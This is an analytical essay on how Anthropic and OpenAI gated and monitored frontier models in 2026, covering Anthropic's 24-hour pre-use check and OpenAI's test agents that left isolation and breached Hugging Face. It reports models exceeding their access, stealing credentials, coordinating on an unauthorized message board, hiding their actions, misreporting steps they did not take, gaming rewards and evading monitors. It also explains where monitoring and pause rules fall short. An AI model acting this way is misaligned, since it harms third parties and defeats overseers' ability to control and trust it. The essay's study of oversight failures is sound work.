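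The new procedure put an approval gate in front of those agents. For 24 hours, only a small test group could use the first deployable version of the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen light assessments side by side, including these:

| Assessment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Automated audit, in which another AI model probes the new one | Misbehavior across many invented situations |
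| The same audit with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed | Good behavior that depends on suspecting a test |
| Tests of skill at evading safeguards | Whether the model could hide a harmful act |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance | Dangerous abilities that the model conceals |
| Tests of reasoning without written steps | How much the model could plan unseen |
| Replay of a week of real prompts from staff's coding agents | Problems in ordinary work |
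| Review of recent behavior in training | Bad habits the model had already shown |
| Attempts by security specialists to provoke a theft | Willingness to steal the model's own weights or the company's most sensitive keys |

The team combined its findings into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block. Staff began using the model on February 24.

Like the labs' other approvers, the research leaders had an interest in using the model. Anthropic's description of the procedure also doesn't specify any result that would have prevented internal use. Unless such a result is set in advance, tired reviewers can easily approve a model despite a worrying but ambiguous finding.

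Anthropic could probably have made time for a longer check. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in the same month, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. A three-day check would have taken no more time than that.

### What the team found and what it missed

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims of its own that conflict with its developer's, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal its weights or the keys, even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about malicious instructions in its setup instead of following them.

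There were also warning signs. This snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor flagging it. It could do more reasoning without writing anything down, so its written reasoning might be a less complete record of its plans. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out. Anthropic considered these problems harder to spot in such a competent model, but still detectable.

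Staff then used the model widely, and Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. Early versions exposed internal material, used credentials they had not been given, and shut down other researchers' work along with the one job a user wanted stopped. On rare occasions they tried to hide what they had done. According to Anthropic, the 24-hour check caught none of the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring, although one of the worst incidents occurred in a later test with a simulated user. The company admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

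The check may well have been right about hidden goals. Anthropic still believes that no version it tested was pursuing its own agenda, and it attributes the incidents to reckless shortcuts on tasks that users had set. But Anthropic had introduced the check to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. The check wrongly cleared the model on that point, since shutting down other people's work does damage whatever the model's motives.

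Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published when the company announced the model in April, rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reported errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but it conceded that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable ones.

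### Why a day of testing was not enough

Rare behavior is hard to find in a small sample. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 sessions and testers run 1,000 sessions. The chance that they see it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 10%. They would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. If staff then run 50,000 sessions on the first day, the behavior will occur about five times.

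Anthropic reports similarly low rates from internal use. Its monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single responses by the model) and clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than one in 500,000. A long session contains many completions, so the rates per session would be higher, but a day of light testing could still easily miss behavior this rare.

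More test sessions would help only if they resembled real ones, and the sessions that worried Anthropic most were long ones in which the model works by itself on a networked computer. The AI auditor has difficulty simulating very long sessions convincingly. If simulated sessions provoke the behavior a tenth as often as real ones do, 1,000 of them have only a 1% chance of revealing it, and it would take 10,000 to reach the 10% chance that 1,000 real sessions would give. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test.

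The small test group limited the variety of tasks. Anthropic notes that admitting more people would have made the test more realistic but weakened the gate. Replaying a week of real prompts helped, but staff had written those prompts for earlier models. People give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely, as Anthropic observed with Mythos Preview. Some of the riskiest uses therefore probably began only after staff had the model, so the replay could not have included them.

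The deadline also encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Testers with only a day reasonably start by checking whether the model will steal its own weights, but recklessness may appear only after hours of frustrated work on an ordinary task. A longer window would help more with this problem than with the other two. Anthropic also concluded afterwards that it should rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot, so that it can fix technical problems before the 24 hours begin.

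Testers could also have made better use of the model's behavior in training. During much of training, an automated review flagged the model for expanding its own access to systems in about 0.2% of episodes. Anthropic says that training had raised some concern, but that it was unclear how such behavior would carry over to real use. A team that built long, realistic sessions around the most common types of misbehavior in training would have been much more likely to find the problem than one that sampled situations broadly.

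### Testing before use or monitoring during it

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue from the episode that testing before deployment is necessary but "cannot be the center of gravity for control". They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident procedures, and repeated authorization as use continues.

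Anthropic's experience supports much of this. Monitoring revealed behaviors that the tests had missed, and the company changed the model's training several times with them in mind. It also added automated safeguards after finding that the model sometimes shared confidential information through pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic describes only one 24-hour window, for the first deployable version, although staff went on to use later versions. Repeated authorization would address this weakness.

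But much of this monitoring was offline, so software reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened. A detective control like this can't recall internal material that a model has already posted in public. Staged deployment at least limits how many incidents occur before anyone notices. If 100 employees each run ten sessions a day, they reach 30,000 sessions in a month, and a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 sessions will occur about three times. In the earlier example, opening the model to everyone would produce five occurrences in a day. The smaller group could also work without access to the most sensitive systems until the month was over.

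Monitoring also has gaps in coverage. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most of the internal agent use not previously covered, and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The company acknowledged that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers properly monitored internal use valuable evidence about a model but doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice trouble. He points out that the company discovered unintended internet access in one set of evaluations only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

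### Whether Anthropic repeated the check

After Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the new testing was worthwhile and that "we will repeat it for future models". It also promised rehearsals and more tests inside the tools its staff use.

There is little evidence that Anthropic kept the first promise. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, has no section on a check before internal use, though it reports that staff made substantial use of snapshots before the release. This doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the check. The company had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions, and according to the resulting review, the assessment covers the model as released and leaves out some issues from its development. Still, outsiders have little information about whether the check became longer, shorter or stricter.

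The evidence on the second promise is better. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran about 2,900 audit sessions, some in real coding tools on isolated computers. These sessions could include copies of the company's own code and start from actual staff sessions. A set of 86 scenarios started from real sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. Such tests partly address the problem of unrealistic sessions, but they protect staff systems only if Anthropic runs them before staff get the model, and the company does not say when it ran them.

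Internal use continued to reveal problems. Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. In one case, several agents were accidentally given the same workspace and shut down one another's processes, a situation a tester would have had trouble inventing. Anthropic reports that internal monitoring again caught rare cases of the later Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards. The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 can't show what Anthropic did before staff used Mythos 5.2, which came later.

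A check before internal use matters most for a model that the company never releases, because no later check at release will make up for a weak one. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but has not had the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is reasonable to skip tests of how a model treats the public if the public will never use it, but the model still needs tests of how it behaves as an autonomous agent, because staff will use it as one.

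### The dispute over disclosure

Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview's risks on April 7, six weeks after staff began using the model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late under version 3.0 of the scaling policy.

The stronger part of the argument concerns outside users. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, the policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The latest report was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, and its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. By April 7, many of the companies helping to launch Mythos Preview had been using it for several weeks. If their access counted as public deployment, the discussion was weeks late.

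In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic writes that it must publish such a discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model, and that Mythos Preview is one. On this account, the duty arose with the April release and the company met it the same day. A commenter on the post defended Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public. On that reading, no duty arose, because Mythos Preview was never generally available. Others replied that Anthropic had itself invoked the clause.

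The policy did not define public deployment, so neither side can settle the matter from the text. But the reading under which Anthropic published exactly on time is the hardest to defend, because it requires counting access for selected organizations in April as public but not access for selected companies a few weeks earlier.

The weaker part of the argument concerns the 30-day rule for internal models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic had determined that Mythos Preview was such a model on February 24, when staff began using it, the discussion would have been due in late March. The post's author consulted Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that there was a strong case that Anthropic should have done so. The author was less sure, because a risk can increase without becoming significant.

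Anthropic could also have made its determination later, since the policy set no deadline for it. The author considers much of this nitpicking, except as a sign of "an organizational inability to create and follow a checklist". The missing deadline is more serious because it makes public disclosure depend on the quality of the company's own tests. Anthropic did not know how risky the model was on February 24, partly because the 24-hour check had missed the worst behavior, so it may sincerely have seen no reason to start the 30 days. The author proposes that Anthropic decide whether a model falls under the rule before staff start using it. Making this decision during the 24-hour check would give the 30 days a fixed starting date, and Anthropic could make a new determination if monitoring later revealed something worse.

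## OpenAI's internal tests before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

A check before internal use, like Anthropic's, does not protect against what a model does during the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, so a review at public release would not have covered it. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

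### What staff saw and what they decided

The models were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it describe what staff knew at each stage.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Training and tests continued |
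| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to test agents that were using the board to move through the network | Advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, repaired it and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | Resumed the tests |
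| July 11–13 | Nothing about the intrusion, which was under way | Tests continued |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity on internal systems | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | Connected its models to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

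OpenAI staff noticed something at almost every stage before the intrusion, but what they learned did not reach the people who could have acted on it. They did check, unlike Rollo in Leiske v. Kidd, who filed a brief without checking the citations. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service, fixed it, and let the tests resume two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

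The June 27 decision is harder to explain, because the on-call staff already knew about the board and what the agents were using it for. One possible reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so a model that breaks out of the test can look much like one that is doing well on it, at least to someone just called to look at an alert. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. This suggests that the on-call staff had little guidance.

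People who each hold a different piece of evidence can greatly underestimate a risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that agents in a test are seriously out of control, and three teams each see a different warning sign that is five times as likely if the agents are out of control as if they are not. From its own sign alone, each team should put the chance at about 5%. Someone who knew of all three signs should put it at about 56%, provided the signs are independent. Each team could therefore reasonably let the test continue even though someone who knew of all three signs would stop it.

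This is a weakness of relying on individual diligence, and asking everyone to be more careful would not have fixed it. The team that saw the message board in May should have been required to report it to a particular person, and that person should have had the power to stop the run.

OpenAI also found the intrusion partly by luck. The July 19 alert came from agents' activity against the company's own systems, which according to OpenAI's technical report played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating, so it would probably have identified the source eventually.

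Almost everything known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to independently analyze only the events from July 7 to July 13. Their review starts on the day the tests resumed, after all the decisions that might have prevented the intrusion. It covers the agents in detail, identifying about 1,200 that used the message board and 700 that took part in the attack.

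IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and says broader questions about standards and governance remain open. More evidence may come from the courts or the states. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and that other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents.

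### Safeguards that did not run on the tests

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the intrusion or revealed it sooner, but none of them ran on the tests in question. Its public products use classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, instructions for the model to stay within bounds, and an automated gate called auto-review, in which a second model examines an agent's riskier actions. OpenAI also used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous or unauthorized behavior.

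OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers. In its first disclosure, on July 21, the company explained that the test was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). Classifiers that blocked hacking would have made that impossible to measure.

That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor can read a model's reasoning without changing the result of the test. It also does not clearly apply to the instructions, because a model can show how well it hacks the assigned target while instructed to leave everything else alone. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and the software around the model could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

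Monitoring was missing because OpenAI had ranked other uses of its models as riskier. It monitored many of its largest training runs and a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI wrote in August that it had considered these the riskiest uses because they combine capable models with access to tools and sensitive systems. A test in an isolated environment must have seemed safer, but the isolation could fail, and the models inside had fewer restrictions than usual and a task that rewarded breaking into systems.

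High coverage can be misleading when the risk is concentrated in the part left out, as with CISA's exception for its acting director. OpenAI's figures for coding agents may have been accurate but still a poor measure of its exposure.

OpenAI also found warning signs in training when it later reviewed one of the runs that contributed to the research model. The model had increasingly probed its environment, and serious unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the report, argues that this "was not that hidden" and that reasonable monitoring would have caught the intrusion. The claim about monitoring has more support because OpenAI already ran such monitoring elsewhere, while the claim that the signs were visible benefits from hindsight after an investigation into millions of sessions.

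### Would the current monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the tests, but the estimate is weaker than it sounds.

The main problem is that, while reviewing the incident, OpenAI deliberately improved its monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior that had occurred. The monitor should therefore do well on this incident, but that is weaker evidence of how it would handle an intrusion that looks different. OpenAI also compared the July events with its August system. Running the monitors as they stood in early July would be a fairer test of the coverage failure, but OpenAI gives no estimate for those.

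Even an untuned monitor would probably have noticed something. The agents were blunt in their written reasoning, and one described its own activity as "arguably unauthorized". If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each of the 1,200 agents that used the message board, and those chances were independent, it would almost certainly have flagged at least one. An early warning is less certain because the agents joined gradually, and the chance of at least one flag among the first 50 would be about 40%. The chances also may not be independent, since a monitor that does not recognize a type of behavior may miss it in every agent.

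The results for auto-review are probably better evidence, because OpenAI had built it for customers before the incident. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested. However, OpenAI chose those sessions knowing what had happened in them. It also doesn't report how often auto-review wrongly blocks safe actions, so auto-review may simply flag a large share of all actions.

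An earlier warning would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had acted on it. OpenAI had received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and its staff let the test continue.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new rules specify what must be monitored and how to respond to alerts. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that played a smaller part in the intrusion. It extended the requirement to every use of the more capable Astra models with tools after determining on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

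As OpenAI described it in August, the system works in these steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity continuously as it writes, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of the session.
3. If something looks wrong, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
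4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
5. Unless those teams can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the test continued because staff did not think the evidence required them to stop it. Under the new rule, staff must pause a test unless they can show within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

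The change matters only for alerts that staff can't resolve quickly. Suppose OpenAI receives 100 severe alerts, and within 30 minutes staff can show that 60 are false and 10 are real. Of the 30 still unresolved, three are also real. If staff stop only the proven cases, those three dangerous runs continue. Under the new rule, staff pause all 40 runs whose alerts haven't been shown to be false, which catches all 13 dangerous runs but also pauses 27 unnecessarily.

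Those pauses are worthwhile if an intrusion costs far more than an interruption. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts' rough estimate that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. If a pause costs $20,000 and prevents a $4 million loss when the alert is real, pausing saves money on average whenever the chance of a real alert is above 0.5%. The $20,000 is hypothetical, and pausing the largest training runs could cost much more, but the $4 million leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

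On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. If the alert had paged staff at once and the 30-minute rule had applied, they would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the alert came from an ordinary security tool and may not have ranked as severe enough for the rule to apply.

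Whether the rule would have required a pause on June 27 depends on what counts as a false alert. Responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under a strict reading it would have. But they could have called the alert false because aggressive network activity is normal in a hacking test. To close this loophole, OpenAI would need to define a false alert as one where the agents stayed within their permitted environment, whatever the test had asked them to do.

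The default is also weak because it applies only to the most severe alerts, and a stray note on a message board might not have qualified in May. In its technical report, OpenAI promises a framework listing the behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents. If that framework had existed in the spring, the team that saw the board would only have needed to recognize a behavior on the list, even if they didn't understand its significance.

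The pause also still depends on people. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the process as "immediately halted" when the 30 minutes run out, but OpenAI writes only that the teams are "expected" to pause it. In August, the company was still working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. If most pages are false alarms, approval fatigue could set in here too, with staff declaring alerts false after a quick look.

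### Who can restart a run

Restarting a paused run is an approval gate, because someone has to clear the run before it continues. Here the restart mattered at least as much as the missed stop. OpenAI halted the agents' access on July 5, but it resumed the tests on July 7 without addressing how the agents had behaved, and this led to the intrusion.

The new protocol will specify who can pause a run, isolate systems and approve a restart, which is better than leaving these decisions to whoever is on call. But naming an approver doesn't determine what evidence that person must see first. An authorized approver could still have approved a restart on July 7 on the same evidence, that the known flaws were fixed. It would have been better to require an explanation of why the agents had broken into the service and why they wouldn't do it again.

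After the intrusion, OpenAI was more demanding and reviewed its paused research case by case to decide what could safely resume. It moved safety work to the new environments first. By July 25, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

The approvers are still OpenAI employees, and the research team, which wants its runs to finish, helps judge severe alerts. Paging the safety and security teams as well provides some separation, but the strength of those teams is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI says the team remains.

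### What the new rules cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors, with wide variation between tasks. eWeek describes this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models, which slightly overstates the share. If running the models takes 100 units of computing and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total, and the share is smaller if the cluster also does unmonitored work.

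The delays were probably more expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26, and many Astra tests and training runs had to wait for more secure environments. The company wrote that it had "incurred great cost" but gave no figure.

The 30-minute rule did not cause all of these burdens. Most of the delay came from rebuilding research systems that had proved insecure, which OpenAI would have had to do under any rule about alerts. Part of the delay was also a response to Astra's abilities, which would have called for stronger safeguards even without the intrusion. The continuing burdens of the new controls are the monitoring and any work that false alerts interrupt.

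### An earlier pause in internal use

Earlier that year, OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model that had been working for a small group of staff. In one case, the staff told it to post its results only in the company's Slack, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions to submit the results publicly.

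OpenAI responded by building new tests from these failures, training the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and adding a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

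This is a fairly good example of a pause working. Few people had access, someone was watching, and the company stopped, made specific changes and tested them before starting again. But the replay has the same weakness as the later estimate about Hugging Face, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the incidents that had prompted them.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion. A day later it acknowledged that it had intentionally left these safeguards off during the hacking test. The company therefore knew that persistent models might work around their restrictions and had built a monitor to watch for this, but used it for a different internal purpose and not for the hacking test.

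The two controls also differ in who decides. When the monitor for the long-running model pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the work continue. This is close to a permission prompt, with the advantage of appearing only when something looks wrong. Under the August rules, a severe alert goes to teams that did not set the task, which makes it harder for one hurried researcher to dismiss.

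### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In two evaluations, it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope of what users had authorized and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

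*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Persistence is commercially valuable, and OpenAI had also trained the research model behind the July intrusion to be persistent. A company that measured only how many tasks a model completed might have considered GPT-6.1 Astra an improvement.

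The decision shows that OpenAI's gate at public release can stop a model, even weeks before a planned launch, whereas some of the financial firms' change boards had never rejected anything. Comparing a model with its predecessor also gives reviewers a definite standard, although it only prevents a new model from being worse than the last one. One refusal isn't enough to estimate the gate's catch rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many models with similar problems it has let through.

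Shelving a product protects its users. Ray reports that, according to Jain, OpenAI also wants its work on models to be safe before it releases them. The safety of that work depends on OpenAI's controls over training and tests.

### The rules in December 2026

On November 18, OpenAI set out its rules for each stage from research to external deployment, after revising them through the autumn. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse. Training now takes place offline, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports. When someone orders a research run to stop, the model's output must end within 35 seconds.

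OpenAI has also built more of the systems it promised in August. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers of automated review followed by a human response. Besides replaying recorded incidents, OpenAI tests the system on simulated attacks and audits current internal traffic, which should reduce the problem of hindsight. In November it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page.

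Stopping a run takes 35 seconds, so nearly all of the delay comes before the order to stop. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, a dangerous run can continue for about an hour. In July, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several of the company's clusters, so stopping them within about an hour would have limited the damage considerably. More capable models may need less time, and OpenAI eventually aims to shut down runs in severe cases without a human decision.

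The automatic stop for internet access already removes one such decision. In late May, a team saw agents online when they should not have been, and the runs continued. It makes sense to let software stop the runs, because it is much easier to establish whether a model has reached the internet than what its messages to other agents mean. The July intrusion began in tests, so the stop needs to cover tests as well as training. It also needs detection that works, since the agents had been online for 11 days before the July 19 alert.

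## Why organizations loosen controls and when they tighten them

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause dangerous development and introduced its 24-hour check before internal use. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards, and a year later it tightened its internal tests. An explanation of why organizations loosen controls therefore has to allow for those that tighten one control while loosening another.

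| Case | Control | What changed | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCo | Committee approval | Staff went back to unapproved tools | Waits of up to six months | Bypassed |
| New York Times | Photographers' duty to avoid generative AI | Ban on one version of Photoshop | AI features that users may not notice | Tightened |
| Courts | Duty to check AI's output | Some parties must certify AI use; one judge added a second clerk's review | False citations and a faulty order | Tightened |
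| Federal agencies | Safeguards before high-impact use | Fewer uses covered; pilots exempt | New administration's complaints about bureaucracy | Narrowed, with some safeguards removed |
| CISA | Block on ChatGPT | Exception for the acting director | Not disclosed | Bypassed with permission |
| Amazon's retail site | Review of code changes | Reportedly two reviews for critical systems, for 90 days | Outages | Tightened, perhaps temporarily |
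| Claude Code users | Permission prompts | Users switched them off or wrote broad exceptions | Constant interruptions | Bypassed |
| Claude Code's default | Permission prompts | Automated gate decides instead | Approval fatigue and demand for longer unattended work | Replaced |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Commitment to pause | Applies only in certain competitive situations | Rivals that might not pause | Narrowed |
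| OpenAI's framework | Required safeguards | May relax if a rival releases a risky model without them | Rivals' releases | Narrowed |
| Anthropic's internal use | Approval gate for new models | 24-hour check added | Jump in capability | Tightened |
| OpenAI's internal tests | Monitoring and rules for stopping | Wider monitoring; pause unless staff can dismiss a severe alert | Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's hacking ability | Tightened |

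None of these organizations abolished a whole control without replacing it. When they loosened a control, they mostly kept it but let more use bypass it, which is hard to notice from outside. The organizations themselves also reported many of the causes in the table, and they may prefer to give a respectable reason rather than the real one.

### Departures that cause no visible harm

For years, NASA engineers knew that the O-rings, rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, were eroding in flight. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after a cold-weather launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls NASA's gradual acceptance of the damage "normalization of deviance."

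When a shuttle returned with eroded seals, engineers looked for the cause and made a repair before the next flight. That flight often had less damage or none, which convinced them that they understood the problem. They treated each safe return as a reason to launch again. They dismissed some damage as too unusual to recur and came to see other damage as normal because it occurred so often.

*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, reports that Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules. The procedure included a four-level review before every launch, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their information, so the review did not stop the flights. An approval gate can therefore loosen as the people it is supposed to check loosen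 their standards.

OpenAI's tests come closest to this pattern, but Vaughan's related idea of "structural secrecy" explains the July restart better. Staff let the tests continue after agents reached the internet in May, and resumed them in July after repairing a service that agents had taken over, much as NASA repaired its seals and flew again. However, six weeks is a short time for a habit to become part of an organization's culture. Structural secrecy occurs when the way an organization is divided up hides a problem's seriousness from those overseeing it, and the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' message board.

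Anthropic reported that in June 2026, the share of Claude Code users who had written standing exceptions to the approval prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users may also have loosened controls because each harmless session made the next exception easier to write, but new users may simply have disliked the prompts from the start. Tracking individual users over time would separate these explanations.

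Amazon's Eric Brandwine has applied Vaughan's idea to technology since at least 2017. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares people who approve agents' actions to a nurse who stops responding after weeks of false alarms. His example is closer to approval fatigue than to Vaughan's idea, because the nurse's alarms were false, whereas NASA's engineers saw real erosion and reinterpreted it as acceptable. Fewer false alarms would help the nurse but would not have changed the engineers' interpretation.

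Normalization does not explain the changes to federal rules or Anthropic's scaling policy, because leaders announced each large change in one step and gave reasons for it. Normalization may have made those changes easier to accept, but there is no direct evidence of that.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI labs have all the conditions for this kind of drift: pressure to ship, confidence from past success, information that does not reach decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. They concede that "consistency is not proof", because the same evidence would fit organizations that are learning. Their historical cases are three famous disasters, which can show how drift leads to failure but not how often it does.

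### Pressure for output and economy

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offers a broader explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He describes work as moving within three boundaries, which are financial failure, more work than staff can bear, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push work away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work toward the safety limit unless something counters them.

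Extra layers of protection can hide this movement, because someone who skips one sees no immediate effect while the others still work. Whether the shortcut is safe then depends on what people in other departments have skipped. Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium after the people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each economized separately.

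OpenAI's tests had a similar weakness. Leaving them unmonitored made their isolation a more important defense, and then the isolation failed.

If Rasmussen is right, people will avoid a control in whatever way takes the least effort. Claude Code users who wanted to avoid constant prompts could use a sandbox, which Anthropic explained was safe but needed new configuration for each added capability. They could also switch the prompts off with one setting. By August, 62% of users had switched them off at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Federal agencies show the same pattern. They rarely used waivers and more often decided that a listed use was not high-impact, which took less paperwork. Many of those decisions may have been correct, so this is weaker evidence than the users' settings.

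Rasmussen's model fits almost every instance of loosening in the table, but this is also a weakness, because relaxing nearly any control saves somebody money or effort. The model explains which way controls tend to move. It doesn't explain why Anthropic narrowed its commitment in 2026 rather than a year earlier, or show whether the older control was worth the money and effort it took.

### Delays are visible and prevented harm is not

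Rasmussen makes a general point in terms of control engineering: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." At FinCo, a manager could point to a prototype that had waited six months, but nobody could identify a leak that the committees had prevented. Vaughan notes the same problem in judging NASA's reforms after Challenger, because the mistakes they prevented went unnoticed once a second shuttle was lost.

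Suppose a committee delays 300 projects a year and prevents one serious leak every two years on average. If the leaks it prevents are independent, there is about a 61% chance that it prevents none in a given year. When it does prevent one, it may not know that the project it refused would have caused a leak. The delays appear in every quarterly report, so a reasonable manager could conclude that the committee achieves nothing.

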